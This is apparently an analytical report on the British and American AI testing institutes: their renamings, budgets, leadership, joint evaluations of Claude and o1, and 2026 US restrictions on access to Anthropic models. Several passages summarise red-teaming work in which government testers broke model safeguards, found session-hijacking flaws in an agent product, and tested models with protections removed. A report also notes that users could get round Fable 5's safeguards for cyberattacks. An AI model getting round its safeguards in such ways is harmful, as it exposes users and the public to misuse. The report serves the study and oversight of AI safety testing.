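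The test results are better evidence of continuity, because the institute had to keep testing to produce them. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of testing, more than half of it from before the new name could have had much effect. DSIT, the technology department that then housed the institute, reported some of the findings in a release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, grew from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The institute had been studying both dangerous capabilities and safeguards since its first year.

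In November 2026 the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. The letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety techniques. This strongly suggests that the institute had not given up on safety in the older sense.

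### Was the new name meant for Washington?

The timing makes the suspicion reasonable. Kyle spoke three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and the two topics he excluded correspond closely to Vance's complaints about ideological bias and censorship. Kyle told a security conference in Munich that the institute's scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech", which is an odd point to stress there unless someone in the audience suspected they were.

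The British change also has good domestic explanations. The government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan the month before and wanted the public to trust the technology enough to use it. The criminal misuse team supported a planned British ban on owning AI tools built to make images of child abuse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, maintained that its focus had been on security "from the start", and its early tests on microbiology and on breaking safeguards support this. The American institute kept "Safety" in its title for almost four more months, so Britain was not copying an American name.

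Britain could have renamed its institute to please Washington and still hardly changed its work. If Kyle wanted to reassure the Trump administration, a new name would have let him do so while keeping the same research, and he promised at the time that the work "won't change". Five months later his junior minister Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, told Parliament that the institute's remit was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which would also have described the old institute.

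No public document establishes why the British institute was renamed. American attitudes probably influenced the name and the list of excluded topics but had little influence on what the scientists tested. If so, the renaming may have helped cooperation, because an American official could more easily defend working with a security institute than with a safety institute. This is a guess, and the name alone is equally consistent with the British government loosening its ties to the American institute.

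### What the American remit lost, kept and gained

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been a "guise" for censorship and regulation. He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, and that AI systems would remain secure by national-security standards. Carvao (2025) pointed out the next day that the two promises are in tension.

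Much of the task list below Lutnick's quotation was familiar. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate their models for national-security risks, and write guidelines for measuring and improving security. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to make the centre permanent, said in January 2026 that the old and new bodies had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, a year after the centre dropped "safety" from its name.

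CAISI's new tasks mostly concerned rivals. Lutnick assigned it to evaluate adversaries' AI systems for back doors and foreign influence, and to assess how the United States stood in international competition.

The centre's largest loss was in its work with other countries. Aligning its work with UK AISI's had been one of its founding tasks. In the 2025 list, the Commerce Department gave CAISI two international duties, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The list named no foreign partner. Lutnick's objection to regulation applied to the European Commission, a Network member that enforces the EU's AI law, but not directly to UK AISI, another member.

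Lutnick also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. A strict reading of that phrase excludes loss of control, which was largely a forecast in June 2025. Loss of control became much easier to demonstrate after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which Obernolte cited the same month as proof that CAISI's mission was urgent. The British government had kept loss of control in its institute's remit before the attack.

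The US institute changed its name a second time after Trump's "super intelligence" order of September 2026, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's description of the centre opens with the sentence Lutnick's department had used about serving as industry's primary point of contact, but with "commercial AI systems" changed to "commercial SI systems".

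NIST had already dropped "Safety" from the name of a related group, the AI Safety Consortium, through which about 280 companies, universities and other organisations advise it on measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups for the renamed body, including one on chemical and biological security and one on the "bias and limitations" of generative tools. The American consortium therefore still has a group working on bias, a topic Kyle had removed from the British institute's work. It is hard to judge how much this matters, because NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements.

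### More agreements, and a report on DeepSeek

On 5 May 2026 the American institute added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers it had testing agreements with, which already included OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the government can evaluate these companies' models before and after public release, and a developer may hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Access to such versions is important to testers because a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may contain much more knowledge than its answers reveal, and anyone who steals the model or gets past its refusals will have that knowledge.

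On paper, American access to frontier models grew under an administration that took office promising to remove barriers. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The renegotiation mattered to Britain because the American plans for the 2024 agreements had included a role for UK AISI.

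All five agreements are voluntary. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new ones from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal does not mean that anyone cancelled the agreements, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models that summer.

CAISI can test a model that anyone can download without the developer's permission. In autumn 2025 it released a report comparing DeepSeek's models with leading American ones and considering what they might mean for national security. Lutnick had added this kind of work to its remit. Britain had reason to want it too, given Kyle's instruction to test models from anywhere. But foreign governments reading the report had to allow for the Commerce Department's interest in exporting American models, and allies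 without their own testers to repeat the measurements would have to take the ranking on trust.

### Ten million dollars

Congress did not cut the American institute's funding when US doctrine changed. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The first of those years, fiscal 2024, fell entirely under Biden. The institute was already short of money before Trump returned, and it remained so while his administration's Action Plan gave it more work.

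UK AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year on its website, though this figure does not come from audited accounts. At the summer 2026 exchange rate, that is about $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's budget. Transformer put British funding at almost six times the American figure in July 2026, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put it at about eight times in November. The exact ratio is uncertain, but on any of these estimates the United States, which has most of the leading developers, spends far less on its testing institute than Britain does. The gap began before 2025, given how much money the British taskforce started with.

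Staff numbers are less exact. UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, compared with about two dozen researchers in February 2024. Transformer wrote that UK AISI had over three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI had a few dozen. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it was hard to recruit testers who could earn much more at a private company. He hoped they would come to government for "tours of duty", and agreed that CAISI needed more resources.

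| | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute (2023), CAISI (June 2025), CAISSI (autumn 2026) | AI Safety Institute (2023), AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| Home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Technology department until July 2026, then the Cabinet Office |
| Remit | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; voluntary standards; adversaries' models; opposing foreign regulation (June 2025) | Misuse for cyberattacks, weapons and crime; safeguards; alignment and control (February 2025 to June 2026) |
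| Budget | $10 million a year (fiscal 2024 to 2026) | £66 million a year by its own figure (June 2026) |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number, according to Transformer (July 2026) | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams (June 2026) |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five developers (May 2026) | Voluntary; early access to leading models by its own account (June 2026) |
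| Legal powers over developers | None (July 2026) | None (July 2026) |

These budgets affect cooperation because a partner needs something to exchange. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Fewer testers with less money will probably find fewer flaws, but CAISI may also have reported flaws privately, so published credits could understate its work. The budgets also don't show whether the two institutes share what they find. A small American team might depend heavily on its British colleagues and talk to them every day, or it might have too few staff to keep in touch.

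Lutnick could remake the centre with a press statement because no statute defines it. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to change that, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill, which Obernolte sponsored, would provide $20 million a year, still less than a quarter of the British figure. Obernolte thought the centre would need closer to $100 million and offered an amendment for that amount, but he withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would require. In January, Kratsios had supported putting CAISI into law, though he wanted it to concentrate on standards. Even with a statute, the centre could not require a developer to hand over a model unless Congress specifically gave it that power.

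### Directors and their superiors

The American centre has had trouble keeping a director. Under Biden, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly its first director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, signed the May agreements and resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director.

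In June 2026 the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. In November, Associated Press (AP), citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by AP feared that political appointees might alter or mute findings that the industry disliked. Others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more attention from the president, and perhaps more money. According to Transformer, the centre had only a marginal part in that summer's decisions about which Anthropic and OpenAI models could be released.

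The British institute moved closer to the head of government in the same year, but openly and formally. Burnham abolished the technology department on his first day as prime minister in July 2026 and put the institute in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for him. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* described this as creating a stronger centre for AI policy, but Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. In September its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

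These links to intelligence and to the prime minister give the British institute influence that CAISI lacks. They may also suit the US government, which increasingly treats frontier AI as a matter for its own security agencies. But foreign counterparts need a stable contact, and CAISI had at least three leaders in eight months of 2026.

The two governments also took opposite approaches to publication. Burnham asked his institute to publish its November letter on loss of control, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, while CAISI's assessments had not been public since June. If the Americans tested a model with British colleagues after that, any public record of it would probably come from the British side.

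## What the British and American institutes did together

Published joint work is the most direct public measure of the partnership between the two testing institutes, though they may have done far more together than they published. By this measure, the partnership survived Trump's return to office, but the published work moved towards security, and outsiders could learn much less about the results.

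### The memorandum of April 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) is an official summary of its main points. The institutes intended to

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
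- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- do technical research together;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as national laws and contracts allowed.

Both institutes made the same promises. The reference to contracts could restrict the last promise considerably, because a developer could use its agreement with one institute to stop that institute from telling the other what it had learned.

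The governments described what the institutes "intend" to do, which is the usual wording for an arrangement that creates no legal duties. The summary gives no end date. The partnership was to take effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Two weeks later Donelan told MPs that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches (UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024)).

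The 2024 memorandum seems to have stayed in place after the change of president. In January 2026 the UK government's web page for it still listed no update or withdrawal. The two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, which also covers the institutes, in September 2025. Under its terms, the deal was not meant to "alter or affect any existing agreements", so it added to the memorandum without replacing it.

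### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Before Anthropic released its first Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in June 2024, UK AISI tested it and, according to Anthropic, shared the findings with US AISI. NIST reported that in October and November both institutes worked with Singapore's to test Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. This fulfilled the promise of a joint test on a publicly accessible model.

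The institutes also went beyond the memorandum by testing two models together before their public release. The first was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes published their results on 19 November. The second was o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, and the institutes published those results on 18 December. Each developer saw the initial findings before releasing its model.

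The US and UK institutes divided the work and ran separate tests, but they discussed their methods and what the results meant. Because the tests were separate, MLex, a news service on regulation, put "joint" in quotation marks in the title of *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes the procedure. Staff first ran their tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand to find faults in the set-up that might make the model appear weaker than it was. They corrected the faults and then ran the full set.

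Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools, ran the model's proposed command in an isolated virtual machine, sent back the output, and repeated this until the model finished or ran out of steps. To judge whether a new model added anything to what people could already do, the institutes gave similar tests to models already on sale. They compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and compared o1 with all of these models, including the upgraded Claude.

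| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" tasks among 47 hacking challenges | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | US AISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
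| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The Claude figures are from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which UK AISI also published. o1 has two figures for the apprentice tasks because the institutes published conflicting scores. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives 36%, which would put o1 well behind the best comparison model, while the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, level with that model. The lower figure may be a copying error, since Claude had scored 36% on the same kind of task a month earlier.

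Many of the differences are small in absolute terms. On the 40 public challenges, Claude solved 13 and its best rival 14. OpenAI's o1 solved 18, or 45%, including three in cryptography that no other model solved. With so few tasks, the standard error on o1's score is about eight percentage points. The score is also generous, because it counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. Averaged over single attempts, o1 solved 35%. Allowing repeated attempts is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again if it did not.

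Scores from the two rounds cannot safely be compared either. The best comparison model scored 29% on the apprentice tasks in November and 46% in December. The only model added to the comparison group was the upgraded Claude, which had scored 36%, so its addition alone does not explain the increase. The testers may have improved their agents between rounds or left some models out of the first round.

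In biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Claude and o1 both did worse than human experts in every category except reading tables. When US AISI gave them standard software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, Claude did better than the experts on the sequence questions and o1 came close. UK AISI also tested biology but published nothing about it in either report. Both institutes tried to break Claude's safeguards and usually succeeded, as researchers had with other models. They did not report a safeguards test of o1.

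The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that either model was safe to release. They had only brief access to the models, their budget was much lower than the cost of having people do the tasks, and users would probably find better techniques after release. The agents they built for the first evaluation suited Claude better than its rivals. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, so a better-adjusted version might have scored higher.

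The shared methods matter more to the partnership than the scores. US AISI ran its hacking challenges on Inspect, a testing framework that UK AISI had built, and related them to the British classification of hacking skills. Experts from the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA read the records of o1's attempts and advised US AISI on how realistic the tasks were. The two institutes planned further exercises with a wider scope and better tools.

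### Security testing in 2025

On 12 September 2025, eight months into Trump's term, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a different task for each institute. UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against using OpenAI's products for biological harm in May, and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. CAISI looked for ordinary security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

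UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, met its staff about once a week, and tested again after each round of fixes. By the end, UK AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger and that someone looking for a general way around them would probably set off enough alarms to get banned. OpenAI does not mention the two institutes working on the same test. They worked in parallel, with even less overlap than in the 2024 evaluations, when both had at least covered the same subjects.

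The two institutes' work at Anthropic was closer to a common project. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both tested several versions of the same safeguard, a system for detecting and blocking attempts to get round Claude's rules. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found several kinds of weakness, one serious enough that Anthropic redesigned the system's structure. Anthropic credits the findings to government testers in general, so readers cannot tell how much either institute contributed or whether they shared attacks.

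Both governments confirmed that they had cooperated. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) said that CAISI's research and evaluations "were completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* called the collaboration successful and said the institute looked forward to more. The American statement is the stronger evidence. It credited the British institute by name, although CAISI's task list of June 2025 had named no foreign partner, and it began by citing the president's Action Plan.

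In some respects the institutes had better access than in 2024. Both developers supplied internal documents, unfinished safeguards and versions of their models with some or all protections removed. The testing lasted for months, whereas in 2024 the institutes had complained that a short period of access limited their conclusions. OpenAI now argued that continuing work can be more valuable than a single evaluation before release, which would be a technical reason for the change of format, unrelated to who was president.

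The public, however, received less information in 2025. The institutes' 2024 reports were long and technical, with scores, margins of error and lists of shortcomings. In 2025 the details came from the developers, who had an interest in presenting each flaw together with its fix. Attackers could use details of how to defeat a safeguard, which is a good reason to withhold them. That reason applies much less to test scores, but neither developer's account included scores that would let a reader compare its models with others.

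Both 2024 evaluations measured whether a model could do software engineering and improve other AI models, which bears on how fast AI might advance with little human involvement. The developers' 2025 accounts don't mention this subject. They are about attackers and how to stop them. That focus fits the American remit of June 2025, but it also fits the British one of February. UK AISI continued to study human control of AI, so the change shows up more in the institutes' joint work than in UK AISI's own.

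### The Tech Prosperity Deal

The two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, civil nuclear energy and quantum technology. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI announced £31 billion of British investment alongside it, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. The passage on the institutes comes last of the eight points on AI in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. It commits them to "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation", and lists three ways of pursuing it:

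- "working towards best practices in metrology and standards development for AI models";
- learning more about what the most capable models can do;
- "exchanging talent between the Institutes".

Metrology, the science of measurement, is NIST's traditional business. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the passage "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The refocusing is more evident than the strengthening. The passage omits the 2024 memorandum's promises of a joint test, broad sharing of information and similar partnerships with other countries, and it does not use the word "safety". Its wording on staff exchanges is slightly firmer, since in 2024 the institutes intended only to explore them.

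The deal creates no legal obligations and commits no money, and either government can end it with 180 days' notice. Under its third section, it takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. The 2024 summary includes no such condition. By signing, Britain got a written commitment from the Trump administration to the institutes' partnership, but accepted that it would depend on talks about food, taxes and tariffs.

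Three months later, in the week of 8 December, Washington used the condition to stop carrying out the deal, and British officials confirmed the pause on 16 December, according to *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* by BISI, a British research institute. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that Britain must first make "substantial progress" on trade (TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*). The American statement quoted in Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) cites the deal's third section.

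None of the reported disputes was about testing AI models. The American complaints concerned digital regulation and food standards, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025), and the Financial Times also reported complaints about British rules on industrial goods. The longest-running dispute was over the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. It raises about £800 million a year, mainly from American companies. USTR's *Fact Sheet* on the trade agreement had called the tax "discriminatory, unjustified" in May. UK Parliament's *UK-US Trade* (2025) reports that talks in November covered digital matters and non-tariff barriers. Peter Kyle, by then trade secretary, negotiated in Washington the week before the announcement.

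In February 2026 the two governments tentatively resumed work on the deal, starting with nuclear power and a summit on fusion, according to a Financial Times article summarized in Reuters' *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. Reuters could not verify the article. *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the same article by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, adds that the parts on AI and quantum computing were not progressing.

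In August, Britain indicated that it might reconsider its digital services tax after Trump threatened a 100% tariff and his administration warned that this was "not a bluff" (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Britain apparently held that a global arrangement should eventually replace the tax. At the end of October, Kirkwood still described the deal's revival as partial, with no agreement on the tax or on online safety rules. By then, companies had abandoned some of the promised investment.

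The suspension probably did little direct damage to the institutes' work. They had tested models together for a year before the deal existed, and the 2024 memorandum did not depend on it. But British officials now knew that Washington was prepared to hold up an agreement covering AI testing because of a dispute over food. This was a result of the new American approach, which treats technology partnerships as part of trade policy. Britain accepted that approach because it wanted the investment.

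### The published record

| Date | Joint or parallel work | Who described it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | UK AISI tests the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shares results with US AISI | Anthropic | That the test and the exchange took place |
| October to November 2024 | Both institutes and Singapore's test Llama 3.1 | The institutes | Methods and lessons about testing jointly |
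| 19 November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet: biology, hacking, software and safeguards | Both institutes | Methods, scores and limits, but no British results on biology |
| 18 December 2024 | o1: biology, hacking and software | Both institutes | Methods, scores and limits, but no British results on biology |
| 12 September 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5: product security (CAISI) and biological safeguards (UK AISI) | OpenAI | Kinds of flaws and repairs, with few figures |
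| 12 September 2025 | Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic | Kinds of flaws and repairs, without scores |
| 25 September 2025 | The same work with both developers | NIST | Confirmation that the institutes were partners |

Joint work continued after January 2025, but it moved towards security and became harder to see from outside. It is uncertain whether it shrank, because two full evaluations within a month are too few to establish a normal rate. The first also came out two days before the Network published its mission statement in San Francisco, when the Biden administration had strong reason to want results to show.

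The institutes kept working through the nearly nine months between the o1 report and the developers' accounts, although the lack of a third report of the same kind could easily have suggested that the partnership was over. By August 2025, UK AISI had been meeting OpenAI almost weekly since May, CAISI had just found the two flaws, and both institutes had tested Anthropic's safeguards.

The same caution applies after September 2025, where the table ends. Joint work, and even joint publications, may well have continued, but the conditions for publishing got worse in 2026. CAISI's assessments stopped appearing in June. In September, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, which ruled out a joint pre-release test.

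Some cooperation would not be made public in any year. UK AISI withheld its biology results, which are the most relevant to weapons, even in 2024, when both governments were eager to publicise the partnership. NSA staff helped interpret tests of o1 under Biden, and Trump's order of June 2026 gave the agency a larger role. If the NSA now compares findings with British intelligence, the two countries could be cooperating more closely than in 2024, and the table would not show it.

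## How Britain lost and regained early access to American models in 2026

Two institutes can test a model together only if both have access to it. Until June 2026, UK AISI mostly arranged its access directly with the companies. Then the US government began deciding which foreigners could use the most capable models. In September, White House officials reportedly asked two companies to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them. In October, a British minister announced that UK AISI would get early access after all.

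### Access before the June letter

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published findings six days later. The preview version of Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British ministers cited the testing almost immediately in the government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) of 15 April.

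Anthropic released two successors in June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was for selected users only. UK AISI tested both before release. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with that access, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither model was available in any country by then.

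### The letter of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to tell Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the requirement as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick acted after Amazon reportedly warned officials that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks.

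The document was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, without first having to publish a general rule. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published by Mondaq, the letter cites two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

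Mayer Brown found several steps in this reasoning that Commerce had never taken before. The department treated the model itself as the controlled item, whereas a Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration had decided not to enforce, covered only model weights. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence is also limited to particular countries, while Lutnick's requirement applied equally to Canadians, Britons and Russians.

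Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it went beyond what the statute allows. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, so the courts may never settle the question, and the department could rely on the same legal theory again.

Anthropic complied the same day by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans, saying it had no technically feasible way to block only foreign persons at such short notice. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough, because many people reach these models through other companies' software. A foreign employee might use Fable 5 through a sales tool or a coding program without opening an Anthropic account, according to National Law Review. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company agreed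 the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

Under the letter's wording, a British government tester needed a licence like any other foreigner. It is less clear what UK AISI lost in practice, since it had already finished its pre-release tests. When a peer asked in the Lords whether the institute could still work closely with its American counterparts, the minister said the government was "in touch with the US Government" but did not say whether the institute still had access to the models.

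The European Union's loss was clearer than Britain's. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version.

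### Eighteen days of controls

Lutnick relaxed the requirement on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. His second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The partners reportedly numbered more than 100 companies and agencies (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*), and all of them were American. British engineers could therefore use Mythos 5 again if they worked for one of these companies, but not if they worked for the British government. This suggests that officials had come to care more about which organisations held the model than about users' nationality.

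On 30 June the Commerce Department removed the restrictions on both models, eighteen days after imposing them. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 was not. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to a wider group that included international partners.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick also wrote in his letter that Anthropic "has agreed to proactively detect and address security risks" in the models, to collaborate with the government on future releases and to notify it of malicious activity. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to UK AISI, but these commitments gave it good reason to ask Washington first.

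### GPT-5.6, Gold Eagle and the August review

In the same week, the White House cybersecurity office (ONCD) and the president's science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing the models first to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and said it had told the government who they were.

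In July CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding, under a programme called Gold Eagle, which organisations could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The two companies use these schemes to give selected users their strongest models for cyber defence. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that the White House called participation voluntary. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an administration official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

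The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Under Trump's order of 2 June, the government and developers were already choosing early partners together in a voluntary process. A company that had seen Anthropic lose its two newest products for more than two weeks would probably not give a model to anyone the White House had objected to, even if it had the formal right to do so. Public evidence does not show whether officials ever rejected a name from a list, or whether UK AISI counted as a partner under the programme. Officials may have handled government testers separately from Glasswing members, because testers want to find out what a model can do and members want to repair their own systems.

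On 4 August the administration met technology companies to finalise a pre-release security review for advanced models. The review would apply only to "closed" models, which remain under their developers' control, and officials had not published how it would work, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Nearly all the models that UK AISI needs a company's help to examine are closed.

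### Mythos 5.1 goes to no one abroad

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had given the model to comparable American organisations before the release, but not to UK AISI. According to the newspaper, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

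The best evidence for the refusal is a letter from Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Byrne had already complained on 7 September that the institute took almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting, and then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

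This statement comes from a named official writing to Parliament, so it is much stronger evidence than a newspaper's anonymous sources. His wider claim is still second-hand, since he was passing on what Anthropic had told the institute about everyone else. The claim fits what is known of ENISA, which began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks but did not get 5.1.

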